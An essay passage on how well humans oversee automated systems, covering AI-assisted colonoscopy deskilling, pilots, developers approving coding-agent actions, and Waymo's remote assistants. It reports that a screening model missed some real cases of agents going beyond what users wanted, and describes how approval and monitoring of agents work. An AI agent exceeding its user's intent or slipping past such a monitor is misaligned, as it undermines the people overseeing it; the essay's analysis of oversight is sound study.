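Some reviewers have plenty of time but still miss errors because they are out of practice. Bainbridge predicted this in 1983. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7 per cent of patients with this help and 36.7 per cent without it.

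Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined what happens when doctors who have become used to AI work without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

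The drop in the detection rate may not be due to AI, because the doctors weren't randomly assigned to be exposed to it and something else may have changed over the winter. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Zhou notes that they did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find, and that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been assigned to that group at random. The average number of adenomas per patient fell by an amount that chance could explain, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

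Three months also seems a short time for someone with 28 years of experience to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have changed how they paid attention. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was marking polyps, and a habit like that might persist when the AI is off. A reminder or a checklist could correct a habit faster than it could restore a lost skill. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established way to prevent it.

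Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display. If grid operators are similar, those who have relied on the switching tool for two years will still know how to open a breaker, but may be slower to work out which one to open.

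### Approving what software agents do

Coding agents generate far more review decisions than child-welfare hotlines do. Many ask the developer for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93 per cent of these requests.

The 93 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve without looking, though it is often taken as proof. Suppose five requests in 1,000 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent, so users who approve 93 per cent are refusing at least 65 harmless requests, perhaps because they want the agent to try something else. They might be catching all five harmful requests or none. To find out, we would need a count of the harmful requests they approved, which companies seldom publish.

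*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic report from 2026, found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. This shift from being in the loop to being on the loop could be a sensible use of attention, if they ignore routine steps and step in when something looks wrong. It could also be the start of complacency, and we can't tell from the interruption rate how many interruptions were needed.

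Evidence from software developers is mixed. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. Most said they kept firm control of the design and checked the agent's work. But research cited by Mitchell and colleagues found that developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and had trouble fixing even simple problems. Experts were especially likely to over-rely on an agent just outside their own field, for example when working in an unfamiliar programming language. People may sincerely describe a careful routine that they don't always follow.

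Companies have responded mostly by asking people less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its agent to a sandbox, where it can reach only approved files and websites, cut permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's own use. In its newer auto mode, a second model screens each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The second model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

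Those figures would give a better result in the formula for review than those of the operator who catches 60 per cent of errors and rejects 3 per cent of sound proposals. The comparison is unfair to people, since the operator's figures are invented and the company tested its own product. But it suggests that software could screen every action and a person could review the few that remain doubtful. Few studies have yet tested whether developers catch more errors when an interface groups or ranks their requests, though the hospital trials of better-targeted drug alerts give some reason to expect that they would.

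### A car with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's robotaxis have no one in the driver's seat to catch a mistake at the last second. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compared the robotaxis' crashes in four American cities with those of human drivers. The human baseline came from police-reported crashes on the same kinds of road in the same areas, adjusted for injuries that nobody reports to the police.

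Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85 per cent less frequent, but the confidence interval was wide, at 39 to 99 per cent. The researchers work for Waymo, but the company has to report its crashes to the government, so outsiders can check much of the data. The human baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The study covers too few miles to compare deaths, since American drivers cause roughly one fatality per 80 million miles.

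In a confusing situation, such as a blocked lane, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote assistant, who answers it or suggests a path while the software continues to drive. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. The assistants don't have to prevent collisions, because the car can slow down or stop until it receives an answer.

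This arrangement can fail when too many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by Waymo's account they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to an assistant. The assistants fell behind on these requests, like grid operators in an alarm flood, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. This failure was much less harmful than the one in Tempe, because a car that stops until it gets an answer does less damage than one that relies on someone to brake.

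Waymo's record shows that a system can be safe without a person catching errors in real time, provided that the machine is good enough and can wait safely. This doesn't mean that Uber should have removed its operator, because Uber's software couldn't predict the path of a woman crossing the road and would have been even more dangerous without a person on board.

### What separates the cases

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three jobs an overseer may have: taking over when the machine fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to do better than either would alone. They rank taking over as the least demanding, but the Tempe crash shows how hard it becomes when the overseer has only seconds to act.

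| | Child-welfare screeners | Tempe operator | Developer with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes | A few seconds | As long as the developer allows |
| How often the person needs to disagree | Often | Almost never | Seldom |
| Independent information | Caller's account and county records | View of the road | Code and tests, some written by the agent |
| Authority to refuse | Yes, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | Yes | Yes |
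| Practice | Deciding on every call | Little driving during a test | Declines as the agent does more |

Independent information and authority weren't enough for the Tempe operator, who could see the road and was free to brake at any moment. She lacked time and any regular reason to act, and she had no decision to make until the machine failed. The screeners had both time and a regular reason to act. They also had to make up their own minds about every call, whether or not the score was right, so a bad score was one piece of information among several. This last difference doesn't fit neatly into the table.

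These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each feature contributes. The screeners might have done just as well with less practice, or much worse without their own access to the records. The cases are also not a random sample. The county was unusually open about its software fault, and organisations whose reviewers missed such a fault may never have discovered it.

An operator who works out a remedy for each overload before looking at the tool's proposal is in much the same position as the screeners, as long as the line can carry the load for ten minutes and the operator's readings don't come from the tool's own data feed. An operator who watches the tool switch automatically all night is closer to the operator in Tempe. If a bad switching action could bring down a line within seconds, the utility would need an interlock, because no operator could reject the action in time.
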